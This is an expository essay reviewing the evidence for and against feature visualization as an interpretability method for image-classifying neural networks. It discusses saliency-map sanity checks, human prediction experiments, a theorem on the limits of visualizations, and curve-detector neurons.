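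Fel and colleagues found that this recipe fails on modern networks, however many transformations one adds, because the images fill up with fine waves that are much weaker in photographs. Their method, magnitude-constrained optimization, fixes each wave's magnitude (its strength) at the average over a large set of photographs. It adjusts only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall and which people mainly rely on to recognize objects. It needs no λ and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses the older approach, optimizing waves with random transformations to visualize both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

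### Pictures and the claims people draw from them

One complaint is that a picture asserts nothing and so cannot be false. This is true of all pictures, including the eclipse photographs that could have refuted Einstein's theory. Those photographs were evidence for testing a claim, and the claim was the theory. A feature visualization is likewise the record of a computation, and only the statement someone makes about it can be true or false. The complaint is fairer when researchers use the pictures as a criterion, as in "the unit detects curves if its picture looks like curves", without defining what counts as looking like curves. McCann rejects this practice.

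The same image can also fit more than one explanation. Images optimized for "bell pepper" often contain several scattered pieces of pepper, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, and not the shape of a whole pepper. Or it may have learned the shape too, and the scattered pieces appear because adding another patch of skin is an easy way for the optimizer to raise the activation. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained similar clusters of ladybirds and butterflies from MobileNet, a small network, and took them to indicate "a strong reliance on local features". That claim may be right, but the images alone do not favour it over the other explanation. It is falsifiable, because it predicts that the ladybird unit should still respond strongly to photographs of ladybirds that have been cut into squares and shuffled.

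*Feature Visualization* includes a case where a claim based on a picture failed. The image for one unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The experimenters then optimized several images at once, adding a term to the score that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. People can therefore discover that a claim based on a visualization is wrong, but in this case they needed more than the first picture.

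### The feeling of understanding

Leavitt and Morcos worry more about the viewer. They argue that an evocative image gives people a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is accurate, and that people can see in it what is already on their minds, as they do in the inkblots of a Rorschach test. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. This is a sensible rule for deciding where to add controls, but it would be an odd way to judge a single picture, because accurate pictures can be clear too.

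Their main evidence comes from a different kind of picture, the saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels in a photograph that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision. The simplest version uses the gradient of the winning category's score with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant, produces cleaner images by discarding negative values while computing the gradient.

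Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output layer to the first layer. After each stage they recomputed the maps.

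Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random. Integrated gradients and one other method gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages, so someone who only looked at the maps would have missed how much they had changed. When the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the category, the correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

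In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a "3" might be labeled "7", and trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new digits. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

This seems to happen because some of these methods mainly trace the edges in the photograph. An edge detector, a classical image-processing routine that uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the photograph itself, so the photograph's outlines survive even when the gradient is random. The maps looked right because people would also expect a bird classifier to use the edges of a bird. Leavitt and Morcos also discuss two user studies. In one, saliency maps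 did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about images, and in the other they helped only slightly.

Later papers qualified these results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and an untrained network could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the untrained one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) argues that the checks favour noisy maps,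 and may give a map a better score for changing even when the randomization hardly affects the network's output. It warns against accepting or rejecting a method on this test alone.

These replies show that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether. But for an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, a person still cannot tell from the map whether the network is trained or random.

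Saliency maps and feature visualizations have different weaknesses, so the failure of some saliency methods does not show that feature visualization fails too. A saliency map starts from a photograph, whose outlines can show through whatever the network does. Feature visualization starts from noise, so if a bird appears, the optimization produced it. However, the picture can also reflect the regularizer, or the generator if the researcher used one. The saliency case does show that a field can find pictures convincing for years before anyone runs a simple control.

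### Tuned settings and chosen examples

Researchers chose their regularizers by trial and error, keeping the ones that gave better-looking pictures. An undated essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems describes this as tweaking at two levels, with the program adjusting the pixels to raise the activation and the researchers adjusting the program until the pictures make sense to them. It compares this with psychology, where scientists who try many analyses and report the one that "worked" often find effects that do not exist. When people select a method because it produces intelligible images, those images are poor evidence that networks are intelligible.

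The tweaking also builds in the assumption that fine, high-frequency patterns play no part in how networks classify real photographs. The regularizers remove these patterns because people cannot read them, but the units respond to them strongly. According to the essay, nobody has shown conclusively that the assumption is true. If it is false, the cleaned-up picture leaves out something the network uses.

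This is a good objection to the general claim that networks consist of understandable parts, but it is weaker against a claim about one unit. *Feature Visualization* used the same standard settings for most of its images, and shared settings cannot explain why one unit's picture has curves and another's has fur. The difference has to come from the network or from the random starting image, and researchers can check the starting image's effect by repeating the process with a different one. They can also fix the settings before they look at a new network, although, according to the essay, the field has no tradition of doing so.

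Selection is a problem even when the settings are fixed. Leavitt and Morcos warn that people who inspect images by eye can pick the ones that suit their argument, intentionally or not. *Feature Visualization* presents images for random directions in activation space to show that combinations of units can be meaningful too, and describes them in the caption as "hand-picked for interpretability". These images show that some random directions look meaningful, but not how many do. The proportion matters because if random directions looked meaningful as often as single units, there would be little reason to study units. The article reports from experience that random directions seem interpretable less often, but gives no figures. Its evidence for single units is much better, because an appendix shows the image for every channel of the network, good or bad.

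### Why the strongest input may mislead

Even a picture made with fixed settings and no selection shows only the input that excites the unit most, and that input may be unlike anything the unit normally responds to. In the blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gave the example of a neuron that detects noise, like the grey static on an untuned television. Each pixel in such an image takes a random shade, and medium grey is the most probable, so the most probable single image is a plain grey square. If the neuron's activation rises with the probability of the image, optimization will produce the grey square, and someone who sees only that picture will conclude that the neuron detects grey squares.

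A biased coin works the same way. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the better guess for each toss. But that sequence is still extremely unlikely. Typical sequences have about 60 heads, and there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. Huszár drew 1,000 noise images with 10,000 dimensions each and measured their distance from the centre, which corresponds to the grey square. All of them were about 100 units away, the square root of 10,000. The samples form a thin shell around the most probable point.

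The neuron is imaginary, and Huszár says only that its optimal input "may" look like a grey square. A real unit's activation need not follow probability. The unit in the two-pixel example responds more strongly as the pattern gets stronger, so its optimal input is an exaggeration rather than an average. Olah and colleagues describe something similar in a unit that detects dog heads. Its picture has an impossible geometry, but they still find it very informative. Neither an average nor an exaggeration is a typical input. Huszár concludes that such images have limited diagnostic value, and adds that people have had no practice at reading them.

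Defenders reply that an extreme image can reveal what typical ones do not. Suppose, to use an example from Nguyen and colleagues, that the photographs that most excite a unit all contain a bird on a branch. The photographs do not show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. If optimization from noise produces feathers and no bark, that is evidence that the unit responds to the bird. *Feature Visualization* says that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Olah and colleagues go further and say that a visualization establishes a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

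This argument is partly right, but "everything" is too strong, because a regularized image also contains what the regularizer favours. Without a regularizer, every speck in the image is there because it raised the activation, but the result is the unreadable noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper, which doesn't show what the unit responds to in photographs. At the other extreme, a generator that has learned from photographs that birds sit on branches may add a branch to the image, bringing back the correlation that optimization was supposed to remove. *Feature Visualization* itself describes this trade-off. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images with less connection to real use, and strong regularization does the reverse. A visualization establishes that this particular image activates the unit, but not that the unit responds to birds in photographs.

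A single image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues thought it encouraging that different starting images led to the same pattern, because that pattern would then characterize the unit well. Nguyen and colleagues treat the same tendency as a defect. They mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. A search that always ended at the human face would never reveal the lion. Agreement between runs shows that the search is stable, but the unit may still respond to other things.

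An image that strongly activates one unit may also activate others. For example, an image optimized for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, sometimes more strongly than the "hartebeest" unit, because the two antelopes look alike. One remedy is to maximize the unit's activation relative to the other units in its layer.

### From existence proofs to hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos accept that "there is an image with curves that strongly excites this unit" is technically falsifiable, but they regard it as a weak claim. It is weak because gradient ascent will find such an image for almost any unit, including units whose output the rest of the network doesn't use, and an image that excites a unit may have nothing to do with the unit's role. They think people who see such an image also tend to assume that it represents how the unit usually behaves, that the unit is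 responsible for a specific part of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network.

They cite a stronger result by Bau and colleagues, who studied networks that generate images and found sets of units they could manipulate to control whether windows or people appeared in the scenes. This links the units to the network's behaviour, which a picture of the input that most strongly activates a unit cannot do.

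Critics and defenders of feature visualization disagree less about how to use it than their language suggests. Leavitt and Morcos say that an interpretability method does not have to test a hypothesis itself; it can supply an intuition for other methods to test. Olah and colleagues use feature visualization in much the same way. For their curve detectors, the visualization is the first of seven arguments. Several of the other arguments take much more work for the dog-head unit, but even there they pair the visualization with dataset examples to check whether the unit also responds to something else. They think this pair alone is "already quite a strong argument". Leavitt and Morcos would probably disagree, since neither the visualization nor the examples show that the network needs the unit. They also complain that researchers often stop after the visualization, without checking whether it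 is representative or using it to form a hypothesis about how the network works.

Exploration can turn up ideas that nobody would have thought to test. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of units in the early layers of InceptionV1, which turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. This helps find the boundary of an object against a blurred background. An experimenter who tested only a list of features drawn up in advance would have missed these units.

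### Hooke's microscope

*Zoom In* defends qualitative work by comparing it with early microscopy. According to Olah and colleagues, the microscope had seen little scientific use for about fifty years when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The drawings helped to found a science even though they contained no measurements and tested no hypothesis.

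The comparison does show that calling work "qualitative" is a different complaint from calling it "unscientific". *Zoom In* gives another example but doesn't dwell on it. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, none of them numerical. Modern biologists still accept two of them. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, so a qualitative claim can evidently be definite enough to refute.

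Hooke's drawing of cells in cork could be checked because the cork existed independently of him. Anyone who doubted that cork consists of small walled compartments could cut another piece and look at it through another microscope. If a flaw in Hooke's lens had produced the compartments, a different lens would not have shown them. A doubter could also point the microscope at something familiar, such as a printed letter, to see how much it distorted things.

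Feature visualizations pass the first of these checks easily. The code behind *Feature Visualization* is public and a trained network can be copied exactly, so a sceptic can examine the same unit, not just a similar sample as with cork. Changing the lens corresponds to changing the regularizer. This check is harder because different regularizers produce visibly different pictures of the same unit, and there is no agreed way to tell which differences matter. Looking at a printed letter would correspond to visualizing a unit whose meaning someone already knows, for instance because they set its weights by hand.

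Unlike a microscope, which shows an object as it is, feature visualization produces an image optimized to excite a unit as strongly as possible. In this respect it is closer to the experiments of the 1950s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. The bars that did not excite the cell were as important as the one that did, because they showed that the cell did not respond to just any light. Feature visualization alone does not provide these negative results. To get them, a researcher has to use the optimized image to predict which new photographs will excite the unit and which will not, and then run the network on both.

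## Do visualizations predict what units respond to?

Researchers have tested whether feature visualizations help people predict a unit's responses. For example, participants study a visualization full of fur, then guess which of two new photographs activates the unit more, or how covering the fur in a photograph will change the activation. The first such experiment on units inside a network, rather than its outputs, appeared in 2020, eleven years after Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization.

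### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether participants could tell which of two photographs strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1. The other photograph activated it very weakly. To help participants choose, two sets of trials also showed reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. In one set, the references were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method. In the other, they were dataset examples, which the experimenters intended as a simple baseline. A third set of trials had no references.

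Without reference images, the ten participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With visualizations they scored 82%, give or take 4 points. The visualizations therefore give people some information about how units respond to photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that viewers see in them only what they already have in mind. But participants scored higher with dataset examples, at 92%. They were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

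A second experiment, with 23 participants, used the same layout and found a larger gap (72% versus 91%). Experts did no better than lay people. The first experiment also compared units that look especially interpretable with randomly chosen units and found a small difference that was not statistically significant. This result is relevant to the worry about hand-picked examples, but with ten participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

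One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That seems right for labels such as "dog-head detector", which are claims about photographs, but less convincing if the aim is to learn how a network reacts to inputs unlike its training data.

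It is also unclear whether the task requires participants to understand the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a trial in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can answer correctly by grouping similar images, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, participants' accuracy should then drop to 50%.

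In one condition of the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not rule out a photograph by comparing it with weak references. They scored about 65% with a visualization and 73% with a dataset example, which is above chance but well below the scores with the full set of references. A single visualization, which is all that articles often show, therefore helps people only modestly, even when the photographs come from the two ends of the unit's activation range.

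The experimenters chose such extreme photographs to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. They say they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and did not know how the participants had done it.

### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of feature visualization say that it separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Asking people to choose between two different photographs is a weak test of this claim, because someone who wrongly believes that a bird detector responds to branches will still tend to pick the photograph with the bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict the effect of an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

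Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. 323 crowdworkers took part, each seeing only one type of reference image, and the two lead experimenters also answered the questions.

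| What guided the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68% |
| Dataset examples, plain, partly blurred or mixed with visualizations | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose main object is uncovered | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose patch covers the plainer area | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% |

People can do better than chance without references because a patch over a dog usually matters more than a patch over the sky. The two rules in the table use this fact and ignore the unit. With visualizations, people scored about eight points higher than they did without references and about five points higher than the rules.

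The visualizations did not beat the dataset examples here, as they should have if optimization isolates causes better than photographs do. The experiment could have missed a small advantage, since the margins of error were around 3 to 5 points. A large square also cannot easily separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face, which is the sort of distinction that visualizations are supposed to reveal. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because the experimenters, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

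Accuracy varied widely between units. One unit, which apparently responded to a yellow-and-black pattern, was easy to predict, but accuracy for most units was close to chance or just above it. People also did better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation.

Fel and colleagues used a similar task in 2023 to test their magnitude-constrained images, which keep the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in photographs. In answers from 174 participants about three networks, the new images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images. For example, someone who would have been right 60% of the time without images would be right 75% of the time with them. The older visualizations did not significantly improve the odds.

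This is good evidence that how researchers make the images affects how useful they are. But all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class such as broccoli or peacock. The study does not show that the new images help with hidden units, whose meaning nobody knows in advance, and it did not compare the new images with dataset examples.

In a pilot that Fel and colleagues ran with 42 people, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The patch that did little harm had often landed on the background, which gave the answer away. If the pilot had tested only people who saw visualizations, the researchers might have credited the images with accuracy that people could mostly reach without them. They then moved that patch onto another object, or onto another part of the same one.

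*VITAL* (2025) introduces a newer method and compares it with others, including magnitude-constrained optimization, in a study with 58 participants. Its images did best on all three tasks. The paper points out that the most common kind of evaluation is biased because the class label gives away what the image is meant to show. In the hardest task, participants were not given the label, and their answers were still much closer to the correct class with VITAL's images than with the others. These tasks measure whether people can recognise what an image depicts, but a recognisable image can still mislead them about which photographs excite the unit.

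### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Most of this work used InceptionV1, and later networks might be easier to interpret. They have more units, so a single unit might not have to carry several meanings, and networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with the two-photograph task, collecting over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

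None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People shown dataset examples scored around 80% on all nine networks. Visualizations helped less than dataset examples in every network where the experimenters tested both. They did not test visualizations for the vision transformers because they knew of no justifiable method for generating the images.

The comparison of visualizations somewhat favors InceptionV1, because researchers had spent years tuning the technique for that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to correct for this by adjusting the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network. The study also covered a narrow range of network sizes. Researchers had already built a vision model with 22 billion weights by then, but had not released it. The results are evidence against the hope that ordinary growth in network size makes units clearer,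 but they provide little evidence about the largest models.

Its most damaging result for visualizations came from tests with less extreme photographs. In the easy version of the task, the two photographs come from the very ends of the unit's range. For two of the networks, the experimenters also used photographs from, for example, the 99th percentile, where one photograph in a hundred still activates the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with visualizations, which they tested this way on only one network.

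The researchers considered whether this test was fair. A unit might respond to one thing at its peak and to another at moderate levels, in which case references from the peak wouldn't help. But two separate kinds of response should produce a separate cluster of very high activations, and the researchers found a single smooth distribution. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because several features can produce overlapping activations. Even if the explanation is right, the result is a problem for anyone who labels a unit from a visualization. "This unit detects dog heads" is a claim about all the photographs that excite the unit, and nearly all of them excite it less than the ones in the easy task.

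### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

If a visualization of "cat" shows what makes a network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units across the network's layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the output units of InceptionV1 because training ties each one to a known class.

For each layer, they used a rank correlation to compare all the activations produced by one image with those produced by another. The correlation is 1 if the activations fall in the same order, from weakest to strongest, for both images, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They made this comparison between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between visualizations of a class and photographs of that class.

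The raw correlations are hard to interpret, since any two images will have something in common in some layers. The experimenters therefore rescaled them:

score = (visualization − different class) / (same class − different class)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation in some layer is 0.40 for two photographs of cats, 0.20 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.22 for a cat and the cat visualization. The score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do.

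The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to the cat visualization than to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising, because those layers respond to edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in such details. Low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem, because researchers describe those layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat.

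A reviewer suggested that visualizations fail simply because they are unlike the photographs in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains none of the classes the network was trained on. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those collections still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled photographs of their class. So a moderate change in the type of image does not explain the result, but a much larger change might, and visualizations look very different from any photograph.

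Differences in layout may also explain part of the gap. The check compares activations position by position, and visualizations often contain several scattered copies of an object where a photograph has one. Photographs of cats also differ from each other in layout, but perhaps not as much. Averaging each unit's activations over all positions before comparing them would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

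Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their evidence supports this well if "how" means an image's route through the layers. For instance, it would be risky to assume that photographs activate the same earlier units as the visualization of an output unit does. But the result does not show that labels based on visualizations are wrong. The visualization of the "feather" unit can show feathers, and the unit does respond to feathers, even if the visualization and a photograph activate it through different earlier units.

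Passing the check would not prove a visualization right either. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization that showed a realistic cow on grass would pass, although the cow has nothing to do with the response. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, so the check cannot show whether they explain a unit better than visualizations do. The check is mainly useful for comparing ways of making visualizations.

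Fel and colleagues measured how far visualizations are from photographs of the same class in a network's intermediate layers, and found that magnitude-constrained images are closer than the older kind. In one vision transformer, the distance fell from 1,817 to 1,097. They gave no figure for photographs compared with each other, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. They also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily an accurate one. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may have to look unnatural.

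### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

A better method might produce images that pass the similarity check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that even a perfect method would leave a more basic problem, because a visualization shows only which inputs make a unit's activation highest or lowest. Suppose a unit takes a single number x between 0 and 1, and its activation is either x or x¹⁰. Both functions rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the two units have identical visualizations. But at x = 0.8 the first unit's activation is 0.80 and the second's is 0.11, a difference the visualizations don't show.

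The theorem generalizes this. It assumes an ideal visualization, consisting of the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and both activation values. The user may apply any method to predict the activation for every other input from this information. The theorem concerns the error at the input where the prediction is worst.

One strategy is always available, which is to guess the halfway point between the lowest and highest activation every time. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no method can guarantee anything better, and the proof needs only two functions:

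- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays at 1.

Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is still 0 and f₂ is already 1. A user who guesses 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in either case, and any other guess is wrong by more than that for one of the two functions. The halfway guess uses only the two activation values, so the pictures themselves have added nothing to what the user can guarantee. (Each function has a flat stretch, so one of its extremes occurs at many inputs. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would remove the ties and hardly change the error.)

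These are not exotic functions. The first is max(0, 2x − 1), which is the output of a single unit with a weight of 2 and a constant of −1. The next question is how much a user would have to know about a unit before the extremes became informative, and Geirhos and colleagues work through a list of assumptions:

| What the user already knows about the unit | Do the extremes guarantee a better prediction? |
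|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| Its activation can change only at a limited, known rate | Only for telling whether an input is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes |
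| It is constant | Yes |

The negative result for weighted sums is surprising because they are the simplest functions of several inputs. For example, with two pixels that each range between 0 and 1, a unit that computes x₁ and one that computes 1 − x₂ both give 0 for the image (0, 1) and 1 for the image (1, 0). For (1, 1), however, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

This case depends on how the search is limited. The earlier two-pixel example kept the length of the image fixed, and the search ended at (0.6, 0.8), exactly the unit's weights. Someone who knew that the unit was a weighted sum could then have predicted its activation for every image. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization can help in this way for weighted sums. It does not help in this way for units deep inside a network, the ones people most want to understand, because they are not weighted sums of the pixels.

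### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem establishes that the user's prediction will be wrong for some function with the same visualization, but not how often training produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the counterexamples are simple, so a network could easily learn them, but concede that nobody knows how likely this is. Finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

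Geirhos and colleagues say that the argument also applies to a unit's most activating photographs, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else. Any finite list of measured activations fits many functions, as is usual for finite data in science. The theorem means that a visualization can't prove what a unit does, but people who use visualizations to predict activations may still usually be right.

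Experiments have tested whether people can use visualizations to predict what units respond to, and in the easy task people did clearly better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see this as compatible with their argument that for every unit people predict correctly, there is a possible unit with the same visualization that they would predict wrongly, and people cannot know beforehand which one they have. That argument covers all possible units, while the experiments sampled units from trained networks. The experimental results are evidence that in such networks people's guesses about extreme photographs are right more often than wrong.

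The evidence that visualizations predict what units respond to is mostly limited to extreme activations. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy with visualizations fell nearly to chance. The theorem gives reason to expect problems in this range. For example, the functions x and x¹⁰ are equal at 0 and 1 but differ in between, so a test that used only those two points could not distinguish them.

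The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had interpretability scores from human experiments. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit, ran the optimization, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. For a weighted sum, it would not change direction at all. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and interpretability was not correlated with how far the whole path strayed from a straight line (0.02). They call the result preliminary, and it needs repeating on new units because they tried several measures and path lengths.

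They advise using visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes, so an outside auditor should not rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos, and Olah and colleagues, give similar advice for ordinary research. A researcher may guess from a visualization that a unit detects fur, but has to test that guess on photographs with and without fur, including many that excite the unit only moderately.

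### Images made for brains

The claim that an optimized image strongly excites an artificial unit is hardly a prediction, because the program that made the image has already computed the unit's activation. In neuroscience the same claim can be false, because researchers can optimize the image for a computer model of a living neuron and then show it to the animal. If the model is wrong, the neuron may not respond.

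Several groups published experiments of this kind in 2019. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a deep network to model neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, and Walker and colleagues did the same for mice. In both studies, images synthesized from the models excited many of the real neurons more than the natural images used for comparison. Ponce and colleagues used no model of the neuron. They showed monkeys pictures from an image generator, recorded how strongly a neuron responded to each, and bred the next set from those that drew the strongest responses. The evolved pictures also tended to excite the neurons more than photographs did.

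These experiments are evidence against the suspicion that optimized images merely exploit quirks of the network they came from. An image that relied on such a quirk would probably not have activated the animal's neuron. The experiments do not show what a neuron responds to in everyday scenes, because an image that drives a neuron beyond its natural range is also an extreme input, and extreme inputs differ from ordinary ones just as they do in artificial networks.

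In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied feature visualization to a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 uses the activations of a network trained on video to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex, as measured by fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Bladon and Bent optimized still images for seven visual regions whose preferences neuroscientists already know, so the images could be checked against those preferences. To keep the images specific to each region, the program rewarded predicted activity in that region and penalized the average predicted activity everywhere else. It used the same settings for every region and five random starts for each.

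Most of the images fit what neuroscientists would expect. Images for the earliest visual region contained small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organized in the next regions along the pathway. Images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. Images for a region that responds to motion contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the program could produce only still images. Images for the region that responds to places fit less clearly. They consisted of straight parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes or buildings.

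The numerical results are more mixed. Five of the seven images had their strongest predicted effect on the intended region, but the images for the second and third visual regions had a stronger predicted effect on a neighbouring one. The best image for the face region produced a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face. Bladon and Bent take this as a sign that the method produces exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples. They also found that the image with the highest activation was not always the one that looked most like a face.

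This is a better test than visualizing units of unknown meaning, because the images could have contradicted decades of neuroscience. It would be stronger if people who did not know the target regions had judged the images. Bladon and Bent knew the regions, and they replaced one of the face images in their main figure with the clearest face their program had ever produced, as they disclose in the caption. They also did not show the images to anyone in a scanner, so the activations are the model's predictions, and nobody yet knows whether a human brain would respond the same way.

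## Curve detectors: one neuron claim tested seven ways

A feature visualization is weak evidence on its own, so careful researchers combine it with other tests. The most thorough early example concerns ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues call curve detectors. The OpenAI team expected to understand these neurons in about a week, but spent months on them. They chose curves partly because most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, while many doubted that they detect ears or cars, and curves fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce as many test images as needed.

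According to Olah and colleagues, each of these neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in one particular orientation. One neuron might prefer arcs shaped like a smile, another arcs shaped like a frown, and the rest the angles in between. The team divided the claim into four parts, and each part forbids something different:

| Part | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
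|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve excites the neuron, not something that accompanies curves | It fires for square clocks and ignores a bare arc |
| Generality | It responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures | It fires for black curves and ignores red ones |
| Purity | It has no second, unrelated function | Something without a curve excites it strongly |
| Family | Together, the neurons cover all orientations | A curve at some angle excites none of them |

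All four parts concern what excites the neurons, not whether the network needs them.

### Pictures and photographs

The first of the seven arguments is feature visualization. Every time the team optimized images for these neurons, they got curves, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. These additional runs tested the curve label because they could have produced something else, whereas an image that suggests a label can't also be used to test it. In *Feature Visualization*, the same method changed one unit's label from dog heads to fur. The consistent curves are evidence against the neurons responding about equally to curves and to something unrelated, but they don't rule out a weaker second response.

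The images also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve. The team considered several explanations, including that real curves such as wheels and clock rims often have such lines, or that the lines are a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, but had no clear favourite. Since the label "curve detector" gives no reason to expect these lines, they are slight evidence against the worry that viewers find only what they already have in mind.

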